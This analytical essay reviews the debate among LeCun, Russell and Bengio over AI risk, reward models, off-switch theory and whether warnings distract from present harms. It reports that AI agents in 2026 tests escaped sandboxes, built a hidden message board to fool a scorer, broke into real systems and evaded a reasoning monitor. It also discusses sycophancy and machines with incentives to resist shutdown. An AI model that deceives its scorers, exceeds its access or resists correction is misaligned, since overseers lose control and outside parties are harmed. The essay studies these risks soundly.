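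If he was right, switching such an algorithm on should make people more extreme, and switching it off might help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both by randomly assigning 4,965 American users of X to its algorithm or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm shifted opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had already been using it. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards.

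That is evidence that a feed can change political views, and that switching it off does not simply undo the change. But neither switching it on nor switching it off had a significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than the other. The shift was also towards one side, whereas Russell's theory predicts that people on both sides will become more extreme. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found that replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

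Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried to improve the feeds instead. Stray works at the Berkeley centre that Russell founded. The team used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. On average, their five alternative rankings reduced polarisation by a tiny amount, about 0.03 standard deviations. This included a fall of about 1.5 degrees, on a 100-degree scale, in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. That reversed roughly two and a half years of growth in the gap, which has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. The new rankings also increased the time people spent on X, so a company would not necessarily lose its audience by adopting a better objective.

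Laboratory evidence supports Russell more. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which a ranking that combined personalisation with rewards for engagement made audiences more polarised. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, described a Berkeley study by Russell and other researchers which found that certain recommender systems try to manipulate users' preferences. However, that study used simulated users.

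None of these experiments shows that a commercial feed makes people extreme because extreme people are easier to predict. A program that only predicts the next click gains nothing by changing the user, since any benefit would come later. A program that learns to maximise clicks over many months could benefit from doing so, and Google had tested reinforcement learning on YouTube by 2019. Russell described a real possibility but presented it as already happening, and the evidence for that is weak.

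### Laws and oil companies

LeCun compared AI safeguards with laws, and counted companies and governments among the "super-human and super-intelligent entities" that societies already control. He admitted that this control sometimes fails, and thought such failures were a much more immediate threat to humanity than AI.

Russell used the same comparison against LeCun, who had written that threats to humanity's existence "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. He wrote that people created the corporation to maximise profit, not to endanger the human race, yet fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming about five decades earlier and ran a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race".

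Later research supports part of this. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that between 63% and 83% of the warming projections made by Exxon's scientists from 1977 to 2003 were accurate. The rest of Russell's account is too simple, because the companies also had billions of customers who wanted cheap fuel, and governments own many of the largest oil producers. Few climate scientists expect warming to cause human extinction, but it is a clear example of enormous harm that nobody designed, a possibility LeCun's rule left out.

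LeCun could have cited the ozone layer in reply. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, the manufacturers complied, and the layer is recovering. That problem was easier to solve because only a few companies made the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. Russell accepted that people can measure pollution and tax it, unless the polluter is too powerful, but he thought it would be much harder to put a price on manipulating people's opinions.

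The comparison with companies also weakens LeCun's point about firmware. Facebook's engineers could have reduced the value of an angry reaction quickly, but the company took years because it had to notice the problem, agree that it was one, and accept a possible loss of business. Having a machine that is easy to modify doesn't make any of those steps easier.

### How small a risk is small enough?

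Bengio explained the disagreement by saying that a 99.9% chance of solving the alignment problem might satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell. If failure killed everyone alive, a 0.1% chance of it would amount to eight million expected deaths. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, so at that failure rate about a hundred would crash every day.

But the figure was Bengio's, and neither LeCun nor Zador had given one. A failure to solve alignment would also not necessarily kill everyone. LeCun thought the two sides disagreed about how likely the disaster was, so Bengio's summary probably made them look closer than they were.

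He also asked a question that neither side had discussed much: even if good safeguards exist, how can anyone guarantee that no single person will leave them out, through stupidity or greed for power? LeCun's argument was about what sensible builders would do, but one builder who isn't sensible is enough to produce a dangerous machine. Bengio suggested fining companies that harm the common good even when they break no law, and preventing any person, company or AI from gaining too much power. He ended by warning that people may get little notice before they have to react, because more capable agents can more easily exploit a flaw in their objective and do more damage with it.

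### Training the objective, and fooling it

Bengio had asked LeCun about AI systems clever enough to defeat people's attempts to give them safe objectives. LeCun replied that people could build other, equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives. He compared these other systems to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one program produces images, such as pictures of faces, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs.

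Bengio, who had helped to invent generative adversarial networks, pointed out that learned judges tend to be biased. If the discriminator, which judges the generator's output, stops learning while the generator keeps optimising against it, the generator ends up producing a single output. In a related method, actor-critic learning, one network acts and another, the critic, estimates how well things will go. Bengio noted that researchers use the critic's estimate only as a baseline, which they subtract from the actor's results to make learning steadier, and not as the objective.

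In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) presented a later design that divides a machine's objective into a fixed part, which contains its hard-wired drives, and a trainable critic, which learns to predict the fixed part's future output. If that is all the critic learns, it can't supply a value that the designers left out of the fixed part.

Companies adopted training from human feedback, which is closer to LeCun's 2019 suggestion and is the method behind the simulated backflip and later ChatGPT. It uses a program called a reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings. LeCun deserves credit for backing this general approach, although Christiano's group had published its version two years before the thread. LeCun wanted the trainable part to remain inside the machine and guide it, but companies mostly use the reward model during training, so they usually have to retrain the system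 to correct a fault.

A reward model is a learned scoring model used as the objective, which Bengio had warned about. Engineers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, much like a balancing term Bengio had mentioned. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens as the optimisation goes further in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate its scores, and then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller ones. At first the large model's score also rose, but after a certain point it fell while the small model's score kept rising.

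When they optimised by picking the best of many answers, the large model's score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks when *d* is α/(2β), and the improvement is gone when *d* reaches α/β. Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall.

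The public saw a similar failure in April 2025. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model began to flatter people and support their bad ideas. Some of its testers had said beforehand that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other measurements looked good. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update. Bengio would expect a learned objective to have such a gap, and LeCun would expect the builders to close it quickly, as they did here. It helped that flattery is easy to see and that millions of users were complaining about it.

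LeCun now criticises this kind of training. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he said that engineers can tune a language model for common questions, but that there is always "a long tail" of others on which it produces nonsense. He was talking about competence, but safeguards trained the same way probably fail in uncommon situations too.

### The break-ins of 2026

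In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate each agent. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method, and they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went ahead.

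OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company missed warning signs. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and in late May one team noticed messages and forbidden internet access. The leaders handling a related security problem on 5 July did not know how important these findings were. Their fix happened to wipe the message board, but the agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. A security alert prompted the investigation on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. OpenAI also found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it.

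In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported four smaller incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

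According to Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, LeCun blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the sealed-off computers in which companies test their models. He was right about the immediate cause, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But sandboxes are safeguards, and these safeguards failed at two companies that employ excellent engineers and talk constantly about safety. Both companies had also switched off some of their usual protections to measure what the models could do. The failures did not require anyone to be "unbelievably stupid", since one company connected a test to the internet by mistake and at the other a warning did not reach the right people.

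Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring programs, which are similar to LeCun's defender machines, would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably stopped this kind of behaviour. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

None of this shows that AI is close to causing a catastrophe. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as these four. Its models pursued only the exercises they had been set, did not hide what they were doing, and sometimes tried to stop. The OpenAI agents tampered with records, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the tampering was aimed at deceiving the scorer, not people. Both companies could still shut the tests down and change the models, as LeCun had said builders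 would be able to do. Wijk's group did not examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

### LeCun and Bengio in 2025 and 2026

LeCun's views on safety have changed little. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports his view that future systems will be safe by construction because they will pursue objectives with built-in guardrails, and that careful engineering and regulation will make them about as safe as aeroplanes. He told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but said "we will still be their boss". In October 2026, after the break-ins, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

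Later that month, LeCun argued against slowing AI down at an event in Seoul (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that AI would improve gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful machine could suddenly appear, and that developing AI with proper safety standards was safer than building jets. Russell could agree with much of this, because he doubts only that builders will meet those standards.

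Bengio's position has changed much more. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that looks for technical ways to make AI safe, and by January 2026 his optimism about finding one had risen "by a big margin", according to Fortune (2026). He was much gloomier after the break-ins, which he called a preview of losing control of AI in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026). That same month he told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

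Bengio can consistently hold both views, since a method that works in principle protects nobody until the companies use it. In October he wrote an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He admitted that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. He used to tell himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would fix them in time.

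## Russell's proposed fix, machines uncertain about their objective

Russell had been working on a fix since well before the Facebook thread. In 2016 his group at Berkeley published a mathematical model of a robot with an off switch, partly in answer to the public debate. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) said that the debate had so far relied largely on informal arguments. For example, it cited LeCun's 2015 interview with Tech Insider, which Business Insider also carried, for the view that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to. It also referred readers to the ITIF panel of June 2015 for comments on how hard it would be to turn off the power "at strategic moments", as Alan Turing had suggested in a 1951 radio talk.

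### Three moves

The game has a robot, a human and one action that the robot could take. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human, but it does not know whether the action would help or harm her. It moves first and has three choices:

- act at once, either by disabling the off switch or by getting round the human in some other way
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the action and wait, so that the human can let it go ahead or switch the robot off, again for 0

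Hadfield-Menell's group proved that if the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot can never expect to do worse by waiting for the human's decision than by acting immediately or switching itself off. If the robot puts some probability on the action being good and some on its being bad, it expects to do strictly better by waiting.

As an invented example, suppose a household assistant could sell its owner's old car while she is abroad. There is a 70% chance that she would be glad, in which case the sale is worth +10, and a 30% chance that she is attached to the car, in which case the sale is worth −20.

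| Move | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | none | 0 |
| Ask and wait | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 | 7 |

Asking is valuable because the assistant learns from the owner's answer whether she wants the sale, and sells only if she does. In general, the gain from asking is the smaller of the expected benefit from cases where the action is good (here 7) and the expected harm from cases where it is bad (here 6). Asking is therefore worth 6 more than the next best move.

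A machine built on the standard model would behave differently. If its designers had given it the average, +1, as the fixed value of a sale, it would have nothing to learn from the owner. Waiting would only add a 30% chance of losing that point, so waiting would be worth 0.7 and the machine would do better to sell without asking. It would have the same reason to guard against the owner's veto as against a power cut. The uncertain assistant also has a reason to guard against power cuts, because they stop good and bad sales alike, but it has no reason to guard against its owner.

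This gives LeCun's position some support, because it means people can in theory design a machine with no motive to resist them. But leaving out a survival instinct would not be enough.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The robot really does aim at the human's benefit, and its description of what might benefit her contains no errors.
- The human knows whether the action is good and always decides accordingly.
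- Asking costs nothing.
- The human's decision is the robot's only source of further information about what she wants.
- The robot calculates correctly and learns correctly from what it sees.

### How sure is too sure?

If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, because she sometimes refuses a sale she would have liked and sometimes approves one she will regret. Selling at once is still worth 1, so the assistant asks as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%, which is close to the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

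That changes as the assistant becomes more confident:

| Confidence that she wants the sale | Selling at once | Asking an owner who never errs | The assistant asks if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Learning poses a problem for Russell's proposal, because his machines are supposed to learn what people want, and the more they learn, the less reason they have to ask. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rebuilt the model with a robot that learns a person's taste in risotto from comparisons between recipes with different amounts of butter. After 30 comparisons, the robot's best estimate ranked the recipes as the person did. Benavoli and his colleagues also proved that the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain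 about what the human wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already worked out how uncertainty and human error trade off. They assumed that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, and that people rarely get important decisions wrong. The robot's gain from waiting for the human's decision is then σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(*C*). σ² is the variance of the robot's estimate, and E[π′] measures how strongly the human's approval depends on the action's real value. The second term is the size of the robot's average estimate, |μ|, times the chance that the human overrules its best guess, which is what the robot would lose if people pressed the switch at random. A robot with little uncertainty and an unreliable human therefore does not wait for the human's decision.

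A robot should sometimes override a person. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proved that when people make mistakes, a robot that works out their preferences from their orders can do better for them than one that simply obeys. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when no better one is available.

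Designers could keep the robot less certain than the evidence justifies. In Hadfield-Menell's simulations, this extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

Asking also takes up people's time. At 99% confidence, asking gains the assistant only 0.2, so if the question bothers its owner by more than that, it will sell the car without consulting her. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main result of the off-switch game fails if giving feedback burdens the human. Programmers have this problem with AI agents, whose software can ask for permission before each risky command. Many turn the requests off because answering them is tedious.

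The table makes the design look worse than it is in one respect, because it keeps the possible loss at 20. If the assistant were 99% sure of a gain of 10 but saw a 1% chance of a loss of 900, it would consult its owner even if the owner were wrong up to 48% of the time. Such a robot is therefore most willing to ask when it recognises that the stakes are high, and much less safe when it is confident and mistaken.

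### Mistakes in the robot's model

Russell gave the example of a machine that could stop climate change by a method that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that is unsure whether people care about the colour of the sky will ask. But if its model of human preferences doesn't include the sky's colour, the machine can't be uncertain whether people care about it.

Milli's team, which included Russell, simulated this kind of gap with robots that knew about only some of the features that mattered to the human. These robots disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Robots with irrelevant extra features in their model erred towards obedience and still did better than a purely obedient one. The team concluded that designers should prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

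They also proposed a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever they are, and checks whether its model could account for each one. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. The test worked well in the simulations.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017), whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, was less confident that a robot could find its own faults. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the off-switch game. Researchers now usually call this theory assistance games. Carey imagined a robot that cannot tell a better action from a worse one and records both under the same name. It would predict the human's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then perform the worse action every time.

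His main example is a programming error. A risky plan is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal odds, depending on her tastes, and a safe plan is worth 1. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot counts the −50 as +54. The robot is still uncertain about her tastes, as Russell wanted, but it values the risky plan at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing it could learn from her would change its choice, and an order to shut down gives it no reason to stop. A faulty robot is paired with a bad plan in 5% of games. Averaged over all games, the human loses 2.5 per game from these cases, which is more than she could gain from the rest.

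Carey then gave the robot a hard-coded rule to shut down when told. The human could now get an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe plan and then a shutdown. But in a version where the faulty robot could avoid the point where the rule applied, it did, and the losses returned.

Carey concluded that the theorems were "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wanted a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could check thoroughly and that would work even if much of the rest of the program was wrong. This is close to LeCun's view that machines need brakes. But Carey added that the machine must have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and nobody had shown how to guarantee that.

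A robot can also misjudge how people behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two Tetris shapes, but only the person knows which one. With two blocks already stacked, the only sensible next move for the shape she wants is to put a block at the side, while for the other shape the side and the top are equally good.

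Suppose the robot starts out 75% sure that she wants the other shape, and assumes that she moves as she would if she were working alone. She puts a block at the side. The robot treats this as weak evidence against the other shape, since a person building that shape would do the same half the time. It is still 60% sure of the wrong shape, and completes it. Putting her block on top would have confirmed its mistake. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, she can't stop it by placing blocks.

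The robot can resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the person chooses her moves partly to inform it. If she had wanted the other shape, she would have put the block at the top, so when she puts it at the side, the robot knows which shape she wants. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this works for a limited class of tasks, in which each goal can have its own identifying move.

### When the robot knows more than the person

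In the original game, the human knows whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, drops that assumption. It proves that even a machine whose only goal is to help a perfectly rational person can have an incentive to avoid being switched off, which is a difficulty for Russell's proposal.

In their example, a woman wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

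| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to answer without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0, for an average of 1. They do better if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, since the older code can at worst fail harmlessly. That averages 1.75, more than any other plan.

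The obvious solution is for the assistant to say which code it has. She could then decide correctly every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always safely defer if it can tell the person everything it has observed. But letting the AI communicate a limited amount, or giving the person more information, can mean that the AI defers less under the best plan.

They also proved that a machine that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer to her. This is harmless in a file-deletion program. It is less reassuring in the machines Russell worried about, which would observe far more than they could explain and might come to know people's preferences very well. They would then need a reason to defer other than what they expected to learn.

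### What "provably" covers

The most thorough criticism came from a philosopher who presented it at a workshop run by Russell's own centre. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses a version of Russell's story about Rob, an AI assistant considering an expensive hotel for its owner, Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5. But Alice's answer might be misleading, either because she is lying or because she doesn't know what she wants. If the chance of that is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking.

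In the original paper, Hadfield-Menell's group compared the value of waiting to the theorem that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average. Neth points out that deferring requires more than learning. Rob always has a reason to hear what Alice says, but to defer, it must also give up the option to ignore her answer. If she misleads Rob 2% of the time, it would still listen to her refusal, but then book the hotel anyway.

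A robot that is uncertain about its objective can even lose its reason to listen to humans. If it gives extra weight to the worst possible outcome, it may avoid information in case it is misleading. It may do the same if it is not certain it will update its beliefs correctly, and no real machine could be certain of that, because exact updating is too hard to compute in general.

One reply is that a robot should ignore an answer that is probably wrong. Neth agrees, provided the robot's starting beliefs are sensible. But the design was meant to spare engineers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Another reply is that refusals to defer might be very rare. Neth answers that nobody has given a good reason to expect this, and a single refusal could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible,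 like changing the colour of the sky.

Thorstad thinks machines that care about people's preferences would often accept shutdown, but cites Neth as a dissenting view. Other theorists have started to add requirements beyond uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game. It adds incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, and non-Archimedean utilities, which let one value outrank another regardless of the amounts involved.

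Neth describes a dilemma for "provably beneficial" AI. Researchers can prove interesting results from strong assumptions, but these may not apply to real machines, while results that rest on weak assumptions apply widely but are not very informative.

Proofs of this kind can still be useful. Cryptographers call a code "provably secure" when they can show that breaking it would require solving a problem they believe to be hard. They then know exactly what the code's security depends on, and the off-switch theorem is useful in the same way. Russell (2022) carefully qualified his claim in *If We Succeed*, writing that a robot playing an assistance game has non-negative value to people "under certain assumptions" about its starting beliefs. But a general reader will probably take the phrase "provably beneficial" as a promise about the machine. Russell's group proved a fact about a game, and engineers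 still have to test whether a given machine is playing that game.

### Is this a problem for AI researchers?

LeCun doubted that AI needed a new foundation. In the Facebook thread, as reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell wrote that there was "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and putting them into a machine, and that "we need to change the way we do AI". LeCun replied that the problems Russell described "have nothing to do with AI per se", and saw them as problems of law, economics, policy and ethics.

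He was right that the problem is older than AI. The off-switch paper compares the robot to an employee whose contract cannot cover every situation, a problem economists have studied for decades. But an AI designer can choose how a machine represents the wishes of the person it works for, which an employer cannot do with an employee's mind.

If handlers trained the household assistant until it had a single best estimate of +1 for selling the car, it would sell without asking, whereas an assistant that still treated both +10 and −20 as possible would ask first. The trainable part of the objective that LeCun proposed could store a range of estimates as easily as a single one, which would make his design close to Russell's.

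In the thread, Bengio described Russell's approach as a machine that acts conservatively and avoids actions it estimates might hurt people. This differs slightly from the off-switch game, because a cautious machine would leave the car alone even if it had nobody to ask. Russell wanted this kind of caution too, and wrote that machines should not "mess with" parts of the world whose value is unclear. Bengio has since pursued the idea himself. At LawZero, he is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that would estimate the probability that another AI's action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high.

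### Has anyone built one?

Ten years after the off-switch paper, no leading AI company has announced a chatbot or agent built on the principle of an uncertain objective.

One obstacle is computation. The off-switch game has a single decision, but in a longer assistance game the robot has to plan for every belief about the human it might come to hold. In July 2026 Lazarski and Fisac wrote that researchers still largely consider such games intractable, and they tested their own method on a simple block-building task. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, had got further in 2025 with AssistanceZero, a program that helps people build houses in the video game *Minecraft*. It handled more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and people who used it needed fewer moves to finish. This is impressive progress, but a building game has clear rules, and mistakes in it have no serious consequences.

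In 2022 Russell thought it likely that within a decade AI would swing back from pure deep learning towards systems built from separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability. An engineer could give such a system an explicit range of possible objectives. So far, companies have instead built ever larger neural networks. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer design obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so it is hard to say where in a language model the uncertainty about objectives would go.

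Companies have adopted the part of Russell's proposal that relies on people's choices, through training from human feedback. But this training normally gives the model a single score to maximise, which brings back a fixed objective. Companies mostly keep models correctable by training them to accept correction. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI, and generally to put this ahead of its other values. This does not depend on the model being uncertain, so growing confidence would not weaken it as it weakens Russell's design. But it is a trained habit, and nobody can check it as thoroughly as Carey wanted to check his shutdown module.

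Russell presented the theory as unfinished. In the 2022 essay he wrote that researchers would have to rebuild each area of AI without assuming that the objective is known. Machines would also have to allow for human error, since a program that assumed people were perfectly rational might conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. He had no settled answer for how a machine should weigh the interests of many people, or which version of a person it should serve when that person's preferences change. It might also be easier for a machine to change people's preferences than to satisfy them.

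Russell was hopeful that economic incentives would lead companies to accept strict standards, because one firm's failure could damage a whole industry. But he was "less sanguine" about enforcement, and pointed out that the world has not managed to stop people from writing malicious software.

In October 2025 he went well beyond proposing a change of research programme and signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. He said the statement was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not really a ban in the usual sense. His group's theorems do not yet meet that demand, and he has never claimed that they do.

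## Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some of Russell's opponents also objected that the warnings themselves did harm, by diverting attention from nearer dangers or by frightening people away from a useful technology. Whether the warnings did such harm is a separate question from whether Russell was right about the risk.

### The nearer dangers

LeCun and Zador wrote in Scientific American that worrying about the Terminator "distracts us from the very real risks of AI". They were almost certain that people would turn AI into weapons. They also cited a prediction that 47% of American jobs might eventually disappear, and expected inequality to grow unless governments changed their fiscal policies.

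The 47% figure was itself speculative. It came from a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who judged by hand whether machines could take over each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. They estimated which jobs machines might become able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs.

Ng had a similar complaint but added an accusation about motives. In an interview quoted in Bailey's *AI disruption and jobs*, he said that some AI researchers "whitewash the issue" by talking about killer robots, which he called "a PR distraction from the real issue, which is job displacement". According to Lynch (2017), he told a Stanford audience that Silicon Valley needed to own up to this. He proposed that governments pay unemployed people to study.

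The accusation doesn't fit Russell or Bostrom, who had no AI products to sell. Russell was evidently not distracted from present harms, though his readers might have been. He worked on one of the nearer dangers, helping to organise a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, which LeCun signed, and instigating *Slaughterbots*, a widely watched 2017 film about small drones that kill people. In the Facebook thread, Russell brought up Google's racist photo labels and the effects of Facebook's feed, while LeCun defended his employer.

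Pinker gave the fullest version of the argument in an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety", so adding exotic threats to the list makes climate change and nuclear war seem less urgent. He also thought false alarms could themselves be disastrous, and gave the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example. He most feared that people who believe they are doomed will stop trying to prevent any disaster.

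### An experiment on distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this argument. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

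Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were, and how serious they would be. If talk of catastrophe distracts people, those who read about it should have given lower ratings to immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

| Effect of reading about existential risk | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | not used | +0.25 |
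| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | not used | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | not used | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | not used | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. In the first study, people also became more worried about immediate harms. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study favours the distraction claim. It narrowly missed significance, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.051, but did not recur in the larger third study, where participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

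This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that a person who reads about extinction stops caring about bias, but weaker evidence against Pinker's. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate one higher without rating another lower, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

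Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to press for AI regulation, argue that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. If this is right, warnings about extinction have too little effect on the general public to distract it much from present harms.

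### Governments, foundations and the press

Talk of catastrophe could still distract institutions, even if it doesn't distract individual readers. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo made that argument in *Nature* in October 2016, while Etzioni and Russell were arguing about the poll. They thought fears about future AI were drawing researchers away from systems already in use in hospitals and courtrooms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the experiments leave open whether such talk distracts institutions. It cites Andrés Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

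*Big bang, low bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price, recalls that talk of extinction risk had reached the White House and Downing Street before Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Nature*'s editors told people that year to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". More than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

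These complaints show that catastrophe got a lot of official attention, but not that present harms got less than they would have otherwise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps and questions each of them. For example, critics say talk of extinction increased hype and investment. But the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk, and more investment would not necessarily take attention away from present harms.

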